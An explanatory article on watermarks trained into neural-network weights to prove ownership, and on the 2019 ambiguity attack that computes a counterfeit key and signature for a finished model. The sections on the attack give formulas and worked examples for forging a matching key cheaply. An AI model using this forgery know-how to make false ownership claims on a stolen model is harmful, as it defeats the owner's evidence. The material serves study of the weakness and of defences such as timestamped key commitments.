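# Forged signatures for watermarks embedded in neural network weights

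## How a watermark is put into a network's weights and read back

A weight watermark is a string of bits that the owner of a neural network trains into its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what the network does. The owner keeps a secret key, a table of numbers used to read the string back out. If someone else has a copy of the network, the owner can apply the key to the copy, recover the string and argue that the copy came from the original. Researchers at KDDI Research and the National Institute of Informatics in Japan published the first such scheme in 2017. In 2019, Fan, Ng and Chan showed that anyone who has a network marked this way can compute another key and string that fit it equally well, without changing any weights, and can then use them to claim ownership of the same network.

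### What a thief takes and what a judge sees

In work on weight watermarks, stealing a model means copying the file that holds its weights. RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies might secure that file, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Both models are long out of date, but this gap is still the reason to steal weights, since a thief pays only to run the model and avoids the cost of training it.

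In January 2024 a user posted the files of an unfamiliar and strikingly good language model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its prompt format matched that of the French company Mistral, and people began to guess where it came from. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". (To quantise a model is to store its numbers with fewer digits.) The report does not describe the watermark. An ownership mark is useful when someone else claims the model, and the report mentions no such claim, so Mistral did not need it.

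In such a dispute, the judge, who might be a court or a technical expert, gets the model, a key, and a signature, which is the string of bits the claimant says is in the model. The judge runs the decoder, a fixed rule that turns weights and a key into bits, and compares the output with the signature. The share of bits that agree is the detection rate. The claimant must also say which layer of the network to read. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the 2017 paper, advises owners to keep that location secret along with the key.

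All of this requires access to the weights. If the thief runs the model on a server and shows customers only its answers, nobody outside can apply the key. Nagai and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

A weight watermark also doesn't help against distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, because the new model has its own weights. The best-known accusations of 2026 concern this kind of copying. In February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fortune (2026). By September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI were accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, as Moon (2026) reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Nagai and colleagues tested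 distillation by marking a network and training a second one, from random starting weights, on the first one's predictions. When they used the key to read the watermark from the second network, 54% of the bits were wrong, about the same as guessing.

### From a layer of weights to a row of bits

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small blocks of weights, called filters, across them. A layer has L filters, each S by S in size and D deep, where D is the number of channels from the previous layer.

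The order of the filters carries no meaning. Shuffle them, rearrange the next layer to match, and the network computes exactly what it did before. A mark that depended on the order would not survive the shuffle, so the scheme first averages over the filters:

wᵢ = (1/L) Σₗ Wᵢₗ

Here W stands for the layer's weights, l indexes the filters, and i indexes the M = S × S × D positions inside a filter. The averages form the host vector w, the M numbers that will carry the watermark. In the main experiment the layer had 64 filters, each 3 by 3 by 64, so averaging its 36,864 weights across filters gave a host vector of 576 numbers.

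The key X is a matrix with T rows and M columns, one row for each bit of the signature. To read bit j, the decoder multiplies row j by the host vector, entry by entry, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise

For a 256-bit signature, the key has 256 × 576 = 147,456 entries, four times the number of weights in the layer.

For example, if the host vector is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the key has two rows, (1, 2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1, 1), the first row gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the first bit is 0. The second gives −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the second bit is 1. The network therefore contains the string 01 under this key, though nobody put it there. Any network yields some string under any key, and the owner has to make it yield the intended string.

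### Training the signature in

Training a network means adjusting its weights, step by step, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its job. Uchida and colleagues add a second term to that number:

E = E₀ + λR

E₀ is the ordinary loss for the original task, R is the embedding loss, and λ sets how much R counts. They used λ = 0.01. The embedding loss is the binary cross-entropy between the signature and a softened version of the decoder's output:

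R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ maps each sum smoothly to a value between 0 and 1, which gives training a slope to follow that the sign alone would not provide. If bit j should be 1, the loss shrinks as yⱼ approaches 1. It keeps shrinking after the sign is correct, so training keeps pushing the sum away from zero. The sum's distance from zero on the correct side is the margin, and a wide margin lets the bit survive later damage to the weights.

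Differentiating R shows that each training step adds a small multiple of Σⱼ (bⱼ − yⱼ)Xⱼ to the host vector, where Xⱼ is row j of the key. Each row moves the vector towards or away from itself, and the move is larger when yⱼ is further from the target bit bⱼ. If the owner of the miniature network wants the signature 11, the two rows are weighted by 0.55 and 0.45. A single step of size 0.1 moves the host vector to about (0.23, 0.06, 0.42). The two sums become roughly 0.13 and 0.36, so both bits are read as 1.

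Formally this is the loss of a single-layer perceptron, the simplest neural classifier, with the roles exchanged. A perceptron normally takes its inputs as given and learns its coefficients. In the watermarking scheme the coefficients X stay fixed and the "input" w does the learning, an inversion that Uchida and colleagues warn may confuse readers. (The forgery of 2019 turns it back again, holding w still and learning X.)

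Uchida and colleagues found that embedding a watermark during training works better than adding it to a finished network. To test the latter, they changed a finished network's host vector to encode the right bits while keeping it as close as possible to its original values. A small change left 32% of the bits wrong, and a change large enough to correct every bit raised the network's error on its own task from 8.04% to 10.57%. During training, the rest of the network can adapt to the constraint. They attribute this to large networks having far more weights than they need, with many roughly equally good settings, so the embedding loss only has to steer training towards a setting that carries the signature.

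An owner can also embed the mark by fine-tuning an existing network, which means training it a little further. The mark again had a negligible effect on error, which was 7.70% with the mark and 7.66% without. This makes it practical to give each customer a copy with a different signature, so that the owner can identify whose copy was leaked.

The length of a signature is limited because each bit puts one constraint on the host vector, and training cannot satisfy too many constraints at once. When Nagai and colleagues tried to embed 2,048 bits in a vector of 576 numbers, 28% of the bits came back wrong. A 1,024-bit signature still came back without error, but with a much higher embedding loss, and they advise keeping the signature shorter than the host vector.

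### Direct, difference and random keys

The key can in principle be any matrix, and Uchida and colleagues compared three designs. A direct key has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each bit is the sign of one host number. A difference key has a 1 and a −1 in each row, so each bit indicates which of two host numbers is larger. In a random key, the entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), so each bit depends on all 576 host numbers.

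They tested the three on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 held back for testing. The network was a wide residual network, a common image classifier of the time. The signature was 256 ones.

| Key | Test error | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmarked) | 8.04% | not applicable |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 |

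The random key did best on both measures, though the test errors are the weaker evidence. The gap between 7.97% and 8.04% is seven images out of 10,000, too small to suggest that a watermark improves a network. It does suggest that the watermark reduces accuracy little or not at all.

The embedding losses differ by a factor of more than a hundred. They are evidently averages per bit, and if so, a loss of 0.000476 corresponds to a typical margin of about 7.6, against about 2 for the direct key. With a direct key, the whole margin has to come from one host number, and many of the layer's weights grew large, with a telltale peak near 2. The difference key pushed most of the weights away from zero in both directions. A random key spreads the margin across all 576 numbers, and the weights of the marked layer looked much like those of an unmarked one, so a thief who inspects them sees no obvious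 sign of a mark. Later work and the forgers both took the random key as the standard form of the scheme.

### What the mark survives

The method's first critics asked whether a thief could remove the mark. Uchida and colleagues first tested fine-tuning, which an ordinary user of somebody else's model is likely to do anyway. They marked a network, trained it again without the embedding loss, and read all 256 bits back correctly, even when they retrained it on a different set of images. They then tried pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to save memory. Pruning 65% of the marked layer's weights caused no errors, and pruning 80% caused errors in two of the 256 bits. These tests covered the pruning rates used in practice, which ran from 16% to 78% in published results for two well-known networks.

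These results have held up fairly well. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) re-ran the 2017 scheme on two other image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and recovered 92% to 100% of the bits after fine-tuning the whole network.

Overwriting, in which the thief trains a second signature into the same layer with a new key, does more damage. In the 576-number layer, a second mark of 256 bits spoiled 30.9% of the first, and Nagai and colleagues found that a second mark of 1,024 bits erased it. Larger layers resisted better, and with 2,304 host numbers a second 256-bit mark spoiled only 0.4% of the first mark's bits. Yao and colleagues point out that if the thief fails to remove the old mark, the owner can give a third party a copy that carries only the owner's mark, while every copy with the thief's mark also carries the owner's.

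Its 2017 designers also worried that the watermark could be defeated by edits that change the network's structure but not its behaviour, and they were right. Averaging protects the host vector when the layer's own filters are shuffled, but shuffling the incoming channels still scrambles it. In 2023 Yan and colleagues combined such shuffles with rescaling and dummy neurons that have no net effect. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, measured the effect on the 2017 scheme across four kinds of network. The decoder got between 40% and 61% of the bits right, which is close to chance. Their own method removes the redundant neurons and restores the layout, after which the decoder read every bit correctly in runs where a clean reference copy confirmed the repaired weights. On a fallback score for cases without such confirmation,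 the 2017 mark stayed near chance. The need for a reference copy is usually easy to meet, because an owner normally has the original.

### Why a match counts as evidence

If the bits match, the owner infers that this could hardly have happened by accident. Suppose the owner chose the signature by tossing a coin 256 times, and the judge then applies the owner's key to an unrelated model. Whatever string the decoder outputs, the chance that it agrees with the coin tosses in every place is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. This chance is the same for any unrelated model.

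Uchida and colleagues used a signature of all ones instead of random bits, but a random key makes a chance match just as unlikely. For any fixed host vector, a row of independent normal draws is as likely to give a negative sum as a positive one, and the rows are independent of each other. Any signature fixed beforehand, including all ones, therefore matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Their measurements are consistent with this. They misread 53.1% of the bits with the key on an unmarked network, or 136 of 256, where chance would give an average of 128 with a standard deviation of 8. A direct key doesn't guarantee such a low probability. If a layer's averages happen to lean positive, a signature of all ones is more likely to match by chance.

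A judge cannot require a perfect match, because a stolen copy may have lost a few bits to fine-tuning or pruning. Yao and colleagues set the pass mark at 88.28%, or 226 of 256 bits, and give the probability of reaching it by chance as less than 2⁻¹²⁸. (Adding up the binomial terms gives about 2⁻¹²⁶ for 226 or more matches; their stated bound holds from 227.) Either false-alarm rate is far too small for coincidence to be a serious defence. Uchida and colleagues also looked at the values yⱼ before the decoder converts them to bits. In their marked network, many of these values stayed close to 1 even after heavy pruning, and they suggested using them as a confidence score.

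These probabilities all assume that whoever chose the key and the signature did so without looking at the model. They do not apply otherwise, because anyone with access to a network can draw a random key, run the decoder and record the 256 bits that come out as a signature, which is then certain to match perfectly. An honest owner satisfies the assumption because the key and the signature existed before training finished. But the judge has only a model, a key and a signature, and cannot tell from them when the key and the signature were chosen.

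## How the 2019 attack computes a counterfeit key

Anyone can get a perfect match by drawing a random key and recording the decoder's output as the signature, but they can't choose that signature. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) instead had the attacker pick a signature first and then compute a key that extracts it from the network. They call this an ambiguity attack because it leaves one network with two keys that both fit. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, describe it as the pioneering attack of this kind on neural networks.

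### What the attacker has and lacks

Fan and colleagues call the owner Alice and the attacker Bob. Bob has a copy of the model, including its architecture and all its weights. He also knows the watermarking scheme, because Uchida and colleagues published the method and their code. He can therefore compute the host vector exactly as a judge would.

Bob computes his counterfeit key without Alice's key, her signature or the images she trained on. He isn't trying to find or imitate her mark, so Alice cannot stop him by guarding her key more carefully.

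Bob does need a layer to read. Descriptions of the attack usually have him read the layer that carries the owner's mark, and Yao and colleagues assume that he can identify it. But each claimant tells the judge which layer to read, so Bob can name any layer with enough weights. His computation works whether or not Alice marked that layer, and even if no one marked the model at all. He could make the same claim on a model whose developer never used a watermark, where no one else would have a key to dispute his claim.

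Yao and colleagues also give their forger the original training data but limit his computing power, reasoning that someone with enough to train a comparable model would have no reason to steal one. Neither condition affects the 2019 attack.

A later attack on the same scheme does need training data. Chen and colleagues inserted a small block of extra neurons after the marked layer, then retrained the block and the layer on 10% of the training images until the decoder gave a new signature. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.11% to 89.77%. The decoder detected the new signature at 100%, and 45% of its bits differed from the owner's. They had designed the method to defeat a stronger defence, proposed in Fan and colleagues' own paper, that ties the network's accuracy to the key. Bob doesn't need it against the plain 2017 watermark, because he can get the same match without changing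 any weights.

### Learning the key instead of the weights

Bob first averages the layer's filters to get the host vector w, which he keeps fixed from then on. Next he chooses a signature, b′. It can be random bits or ordinary text, since 256 bits hold 32 characters, enough for his name and a date. Then he fills a key X′ of the right shape with random numbers. At this stage the decoder gets about half of his bits right, as it would with any key unrelated to the model.

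He now takes the embedding loss R that Uchida and colleagues wrote for owners and puts his own signature and key into it, so that the softened output for bit j becomes

y′ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ X′ⱼᵢ wᵢ)

Alice reduced the loss by changing w. Bob reduces it by changing X′. The derivative of R with respect to row j of the key is (y′ⱼ − b′ⱼ)w, so a step of size η changes that row as follows:

X′ⱼ ← X′ⱼ + η(b′ⱼ − y′ⱼ)w

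If bit j should be 1, Bob adds a small multiple of the host vector to the row, and if it should be 0, he subtracts one. The change is largest where the decoder is most wrong. It shrinks once the bit is right but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing as long as Bob continues. He stops when every bit is correct and the margins are as wide as he needs.

Suppose Alice has trained a three-number host vector to (0.23, 0.06, 0.42), from which her key extracts her signature, 11. Bob wants the signature 10. He starts from a key with the rows (1, 0, −0.8) and (−1, 1, 0.6). The sums are about −0.11 and 0.08, so the decoder reads 01, which is wrong in both places. The softened values y′ are 0.47 and 0.52. With a step size of 1, Bob therefore adds 0.53 times the host vector to the top row and subtracts 0.52 times the host vector from the bottom row. The rows become roughly (1.12, 0.03, −0.58)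 and (−1.12, 0.97, 0.38), the sums become about 0.02 and −0.04, and the decoder reads 10.

These margins are very small, but roughly 35 more steps increase both to about 2. The host vector stays at (0.23, 0.06, 0.42) throughout, and Alice's key still gives 11.

Bob could even skip the iterations and write down a suitable key directly, as *FedSOV* (2023) proves for a related scheme.

### Which variable moves

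Fan and colleagues are inconsistent about what Bob optimises. In the extended version of their paper, they freeze the weights and minimise the loss "with respect to the new binary signatures", which, taken literally, makes the signature the variable. In the proof that accompanies the attack, they minimise over both the key and the signature, and the attacker picks the signature at random if he doesn't know the owner's. In Yao and colleagues' clearer description, the attacker fixes a counterfeit signature, freezes the parameters, and minimises the embedding loss over the key.

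Fan and colleagues can't have run the attack as the literal reading has it, with Bob fixing the key and varying only the signature. The loss for each bit is smallest when that bit equals the decoder's output, so the best signature is the string that the random key already produces. Bob could compute it in one pass, without iterating.

That shortcut also produces a 100% match, but it is a worse forgery. The string is gibberish, and a judge who insisted on a meaningful signature, such as the claimant's name, would reject it. Its margins are also left to chance, and a bit whose sum is very close to zero may flip when someone fine-tunes the network. By changing the key instead, Bob can get the string he wants and make the margins as wide as he likes.

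### Why the original task drops out

Alice had to minimise E = E₀ + λR, where E₀ is the classification loss and R is the watermark loss. Both terms depend on the weights, so a change that strengthens the mark may make the network worse at classifying images. She needed training images to compute E₀ and keep it low while embedding the mark.

The weights are frozen, so the network's outputs don't depend on Bob's key, and E₀ is a constant. The derivative of E₀ with respect to X′ is therefore zero. This leaves λR to determine his steps, with λ only scaling their size. Bob doesn't need the images or their labels, because they enter the sum only through E₀. R contains the host vector, the key and the signature, and he has all three.

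This is why Bob can get every bit correct on a finished network without changing its error. When Uchida and colleagues edited a finished network's host vector, they could make every bit correct only by reducing the network's accuracy. A judge who tests the disputed model for damage will find none, because the file is identical to the one Alice released.

Fan and colleagues attribute the weakness to this independence between the network's task and the forged mark, and they state a general proposition about any scheme with the same property.

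### Fifty seconds of computing

Fan and colleagues forged a 256-bit signature that the decoder detected at 100%. The forgery took about 50 iterations and 50 seconds, which they put at 2.5% of the network's training time. Yao and colleagues later repeated the forgery on two ResNet-18 image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures in 100 classes. The decoder detected the counterfeit at 100% on both.

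The tiny false-alarm rate doesn't protect against this attack, because Bob fitted his key to the model. Raising the pass mark doesn't help either, because his key already matches every bit.

The timings deserve some caution because Fan and colleagues don't name the network in this test. If 50 seconds is 2.5% of the training time, training took 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. That roughly fits AlexNet, one of the two classifiers they used elsewhere in the paper. An unmarked AlexNet took them 8.445 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card, or 28 minutes for their usual 200 passes. The attacked network's accuracy, a little over 90%, also points to AlexNet.

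Fifty seconds is surprisingly slow. With a key of 256 rows and 576 columns, the size in the 2017 experiment, one step takes about 300,000 multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a millisecond. Even a layer several times larger would not need a second per step. Either each "iteration" covered many steps, or most of the time went on overhead. The conference version of the paper reports up to 100 epochs, but it is unclear what that means here, since an epoch is normally one pass through the training data and Bob has none. The 50 seconds is probably a generous upper limit.

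Applying the 2.5% to a large model would be quite misleading. At the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, it would put the cost of a forgery at about $2 million. But Bob's cost depends on the size of the key, which is the length of the signature times the length of the host vector, and not on the data and computing used to train the model. With a 256-bit signature and a host vector of 10,000 numbers, a step would take about five million multiplications, which is still trivial. As models become more expensive to train, the cost of forgery therefore approaches zero as a fraction of the training cost.

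### The forged mark after fine-tuning

A judge might try to tell the two marks apart by retraining the network a little. Alice's mark shaped the weights during training, and earlier tests had shown that it usually survives retraining. Bob only fitted a key to the existing weights, so his match might depend on accidental details that further training would remove.

Fan and colleagues took a marked network trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for two other tasks, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories). They read both marks before and after fine-tuning.

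| Network | Accuracy on its current task | Owner's mark detected | Forged mark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | just over 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned for CIFAR-100 | 64.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned for Caltech-101 | 74.08% | 100% | 100% |

The forged mark remained intact. The result was similar for trigger images, which are pictures that an owner trains a network to label in a prearranged way. The network accepted all of the fake trigger images, and after fine-tuning it recognised slightly more of the fakes than of the originals.

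The result is unsurprising for the weight watermark, given the decoder's arithmetic. Fine-tuning shifts the host vector from w to w + d, where d is a small change in each number. The sum for row j of Bob's key then shifts by Σᵢ X′ⱼᵢ dᵢ, and the bit flips only if that shift is in the wrong direction and exceeds the margin. The same d applies to Alice's rows, so if it is too small to flip her bits, it is probably too small to flip Bob's, provided his margins are comparable.

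Uchida and colleagues had already found that this shift is small. When they fine-tuned a marked network on the images it was first trained on, the embedding loss rose from 0.000476 to 0.000866. When they moved a network from Caltech-101 to CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.00596 to 0.0156. If these are averages per bit, the typical margin fell from about 7.6 to 7.1 in the first case and from 5.1 to 4.2 in the second, still far from zero. These margins are for an owner's key, but Bob's key also began as random numbers, so the random part of each of his rows should pick up about as much disturbance as a row of Alice's.

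Bob benefits from the robustness that the designers built for Alice. They averaged over the filters, and they put the mark in a convolutional layer because people often discard a network's fully connected layers when they fine-tune it. Both choices make the host vector more stable, which helps any key fitted to it, including Bob's. Bob also has an advantage over Alice, because he can keep widening his margins after training without affecting the network, while she has to build hers as the network learns its task.

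The perfect scores are not guaranteed, however. They come from two transfers of what appears to be a single network, and Yao and colleagues sometimes lost a few of the owner's bits when they fine-tuned whole networks. When they moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 by retraining only the marked layer and the final classifier, recovery fell to 74.21% for AlexNet and 70.31% for ResNet-18, well below their pass mark. Accuracy on the new task was also much lower with this method. ResNet-18 reached 49.97%, compared with 72.49% when they retrained the whole network.

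They did not fine-tune a network that also had a forged key, so it isn't known which mark would have failed first. I expect Bob would have the advantage either way. If fine-tuning corrupts some of his bits, he can run the optimisation again on the altered weights and claim he always had the new key. Alice can't replace her key if she has already shown it to anyone.

### Two valid claims

The judge now has one model and two claimants, Alice and Bob, whose keys each give their owner's signature at 100%. Unless something about the keys themselves exposes the forgery, the judge can't use the decoder's results to choose between the two claims.

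A deadlock favors the side without the burden of proof. If Alice accuses Bob of theft and her watermark is her main evidence, Bob only has to show that the same test supports him equally well. If Bob sued Alice with only his key as evidence, he would have the same problem. The attack is therefore more useful to a thief who wants to keep a model than to one who wants to take it away from its owner. Anyone else with the weights can also compute more keys in the same way.

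Chen and colleagues consider ambiguity attacks more threatening than removal attacks, because a thief who removes the owner's mark still has no claim of his own. Forgery also defeats the owner's remedy against overwriting, which is to produce a copy that carries only her mark. Because Bob fitted his key to the weights exactly as Alice released them, the decoder will find his signature in her master copy too.

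Bob has not removed Alice's mark, though, so her key works as well as before and he can't plausibly deny that her signature is in the model. Keeping quiet might have helped him if he had erased the mark. Instead, he has to make a rival claim and explain hers.

He also hasn't shown that he came first, because neither key carries a date. Fan and colleagues mention that owners could register their models with a central authority, but they consider this inadequate without technical support. In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a watermark for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses. A key fitted to a finished model could pass their verification test, so they require the owner to publish a timestamped commitment to the key before releasing the model.

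## Why a linear decoder makes forgery cheap

Once Bob has frozen the weights, he can find a key for the 2017 decoder with elementary algebra in one pass over the numbers, so he didn't need the fifty iterations. This works because the decoder is linear in the key, meaning that before it takes the sign, it only multiplies the key's entries by fixed numbers and adds up the products. Some of Bob's shortcuts don't work on more complicated decoders, but he can still forge a key as long as he is free to choose one.

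### One row at a time

Bit j depends on row j of the key and on no other row. Bob's search for a 256-row key therefore splits into 256 separate searches for one row each, and nothing he does to one row can spoil another. Let sⱼ be 1 if he wants bit j to be 1, and −1 if he wants it to be 0. He then needs a row that satisfies

sⱼ Σᵢ X′ⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ m

where m is the margin he wants, a positive number of his choosing.

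Each possible row is a point in a space with M dimensions. The rows whose sum is zero form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to the host vector. Rows on one side of the plane give a 1 and rows on the other side give a 0, so Bob can use any row that is on the correct side and far enough from the plane. The set of rows he can use is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The embedding loss for a single row is also convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

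If at least one host number is not zero, multiplying the host vector by sⱼm/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the host numbers, gives a key row whose weighted sum of the host numbers is exactly sⱼm. If every host number were zero, every weighted sum would be zero, and the decoder would output all ones whatever the key. However, a trained layer is very unlikely to average to exactly zero in every position.

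Bob could even use trial and error. Half of all random rows give the bit he wants, so he could redraw each row until it does, which takes about two draws per row, or 512 draws in all. Because he can check each row separately, he doesn't have to redraw the whole key until all 256 bits are right at once, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

### Reading off, flipping and shifting

The easiest way to forge a signature is to pick any key and extract the matching signature from the model. Uchida and colleagues noted in 2017 that "random watermarks will be detected" in a network without a watermark, but they expected the spread of the values yⱼ to show that nobody had embedded one. The same method works for many other schemes. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a general verifier that takes a model and a key and returns the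 message with the lowest embedding loss. Under that definition, every key has a message that fits it perfectly.

If Bob wants a particular signature, he can draw a random key, run the decoder and multiply each row that gives the wrong bit by −1. About 128 of the 256 rows will need this. Multiplying a row by −1 reverses the sign of its sum and so changes the bit, unless the sum is exactly zero, which practically never happens with a random row. It doesn't change the size of the row's margin, so some margins will still be narrow.

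To choose the margins as well, Bob shifts each row along the host vector:

X′ⱼ = Xⱼ + [(sⱼm − Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ) / ‖w‖²] w

The bracket contains the change the forger needs in the sum, divided by the sum of squares. The resulting change to the row is the smallest that gives it the margin m, because any movement perpendicular to w would enlarge the change without affecting the sum. The forger can leave alone the rows that already have the right bit and a wide enough margin.

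If the host vector is w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and the row is (1, 2, −1, 0.5), the products are 0.5, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. They add up to 0.2, so the decoder reads a 1. If Bob wants a 0 with a margin of 0.1, the sum has to fall from 0.2 to −0.1, a change of −0.3. The squares of the host numbers add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.46, so he adds −0.3/0.46, or about −0.652, times the host vector to the row. The new row is about (0.674, 2.130, −1.065, 0.239). Its products are about 0.337, −0.426, −0.107 and 0.096, which add up to −0.1, so the decoder reads a 0.

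The original row, treated as a vector, has length 2.5. The shift moves it by only 0.44, whereas negating the row would have moved it by 5.

Shifting produces the same key as the attack of 2019 if Bob starts from the same row and stops at the same margin. Each gradient step in that attack adds a multiple of the host vector w to a row, so after any number of steps the row equals its starting value plus a multiple of w. The formula gives that multiple directly.

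| Method | Can Bob choose the signature? | Can he choose the margins? | Multiplications for 256 bits and 576 host numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off | No | No | 147,456 |
| Flipping | Yes | No | 147,456 |
| Shifting | Yes | Yes | About 295,000 |

The margins have no upper limit unless the scheme limits the size of a row. Multiplying a row by ten makes its margin ten times as wide without changing the bit, so Bob could also flip the rows that give the wrong bit and then scale up any rows with narrow margins.

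Restricting the form of the key may not prevent forgery. Two of the three key designs in the 2017 paper allow only a few values. With a direct key, Bob picks a positive host number when he wants a 1 and a negative one when he wants a 0. The only complication is that he might run out of one kind if the rules forbid reusing numbers. With a difference key, he changes a bit by swapping the 1 and the −1. Gradient descent doesn't work on either kind of key because the entries can't be adjusted gradually, but Bob can forge both by searching a list of 576 numbers.

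### The cost of a forgery and the cost of a network

Nearly all the work goes into computing the sums, which take one multiplication for each of the 147,456 entries in the key. Shifting every row takes about the same number of multiplications.

The layer sizes that Uchida and colleagues list are enough to estimate how much computation it took to train the network. Its main convolutional layers need about 160 million multiplications to classify one small image. Training on an image takes roughly three times as many, because the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, needs about twice as many as the forward pass. They trained on 50,000 images for 200 epochs, or ten million images in total, which took about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. This is more than 30 billion times as many as reading off a signature takes. Classifying a single image takes about a thousand times as many multiplications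 as the forgery.

Forging a signature takes little computation because Bob processes no training data and can solve for each row of the key separately. Fan and colleagues instead credit the number of unknowns, saying that a key and signature have far fewer numbers to find than the network has weights. That is true for the 256-bit signature, whose key has about an eighth as many entries as the network has weights, but the explanation fails for longer signatures. A 2,048-bit signature in the network's largest marked layer, which has 2,304 host numbers, needs a key of 4.7 million entries, about four times the number of weights in the whole network. Bob can still forge it with a small fraction of the computation needed to classify one image.

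### Why Alice's problem is harder

Alice and Bob have to satisfy the same 256 conditions. Alice can change only the host vector, so she has 576 unknowns, which all the bits share. Bob can change only the key, which gives him 576 unknowns for each bit, or 147,456 in total.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, describe Alice's task as training a perceptron. The host vector supplies the perceptron's weights, the parts of her key are the training examples, and the bits of her signature are the labels. Training has to find one set of weights that classifies every example correctly. In these terms, Bob takes a finished perceptron and picks examples that it already classifies the way he wants. He can find such examples for any perceptron whose weights are not all zero.

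Alice's conditions can conflict, because a change to the host vector that helps one bit may harm another. Uchida and colleagues marked the 576-number layer with signatures of four lengths:

| Signature length | Embedding loss | Typical margin, if the loss is an average per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 0.000476 | 7.6 |
| 512 bits | 0.000811 | 7.1 |
| 1,024 bits | 0.0674 | 2.7 |
| 2,048 bits | 0.535 | none (many bits are wrong) |

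The loss rises only slightly up to 512 bits, then increases by a factor of more than 80 at 1,024 bits. At 2,048 bits it approaches 0.693, the loss of a decoder that assigns every bit a probability of 0.5.

Alice only has to get the sign of each sum right, which is easier than giving it an exact value. Uchida and colleagues say that the problem becomes overdetermined once there are more bits than host numbers, but that would be the right limit only if she needed exact values. A result about perceptrons that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that random sign conditions can almost always be met together when there are well under two for each unknown, and almost never when there are well over two. For 576 host numbers the changeover is at 1,152 bits, which fits the error rates of zero at 1,024 bits and 28% at 2,048.

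A longer signature can even carry less information than a shorter one. Li and colleagues show that a signature conveys at most its length in bits multiplied by 1 − H(ε). The variable ε is the share of wrong bits, and H is the entropy function, which rises from 0 when there are no errors to 1 when half the bits are wrong. With 28% of its bits wrong, a 2,048-bit signature conveys at most about 300 bits, far fewer than the 1,024 bits conveyed by a 1,024-bit signature with no errors.

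Alice also has to keep the network accurate. When Uchida and colleagues embedded 2,048 bits in a layer with 1,152 host numbers, the network's error was 8.93%, compared with 7.98% for a 256-bit signature in the same layer. But in the largest layer, 2,048 bits did not visibly raise the error (7.75%, compared with 7.92% for 256 bits), so an owner who wants a long signature needs a large layer.

Sharing becomes a practical problem in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each may want its own watermark in the shared weights. *FedIPR* (2021) warns that these watermarks may conflict and derives conditions under which they can coexist. When *FedSOV* tested that scheme with more and more participants, the detection rate fell towards 50%, no better than guessing.

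Forgers don't interfere with each other like this, and their signatures can be any length. Bob could extract one from a host vector of just one number. If the number is 0.3, a key entry of 5 gives a 1 and an entry of −5 gives a 0, so he only has to choose the sign of one key entry for each bit. All the information in his signature then comes from those signs, whereas Alice has to embed hers in the weights.

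### Decoders that are not linear

Bob's formula requires the decoder to be linear in the key, but not in the weights, because he never changes the weights. DeepSigns, a scheme from 2019, reads its mark from activations, the numbers that a layer produces when the network processes an image. These depend on the weights in a complicated way. But as Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe it, the owner then averages the activations for a set of secret images and multiplies the averages by a secret matrix, as in the 2017 scheme. If Bob may choose his own images, he can run them through the network and use the averaged activations as a host vector.

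Some linear decoders give him more freedom than the original. In the general form that Li and colleagues write down, the key includes a bias, a number that the decoder adds to each sum. Bob could then leave his rows alone and adjust only the biases. (If he made them very large, the key would produce his signature from almost any network, and a judge could discover this by trying the key on another model.)

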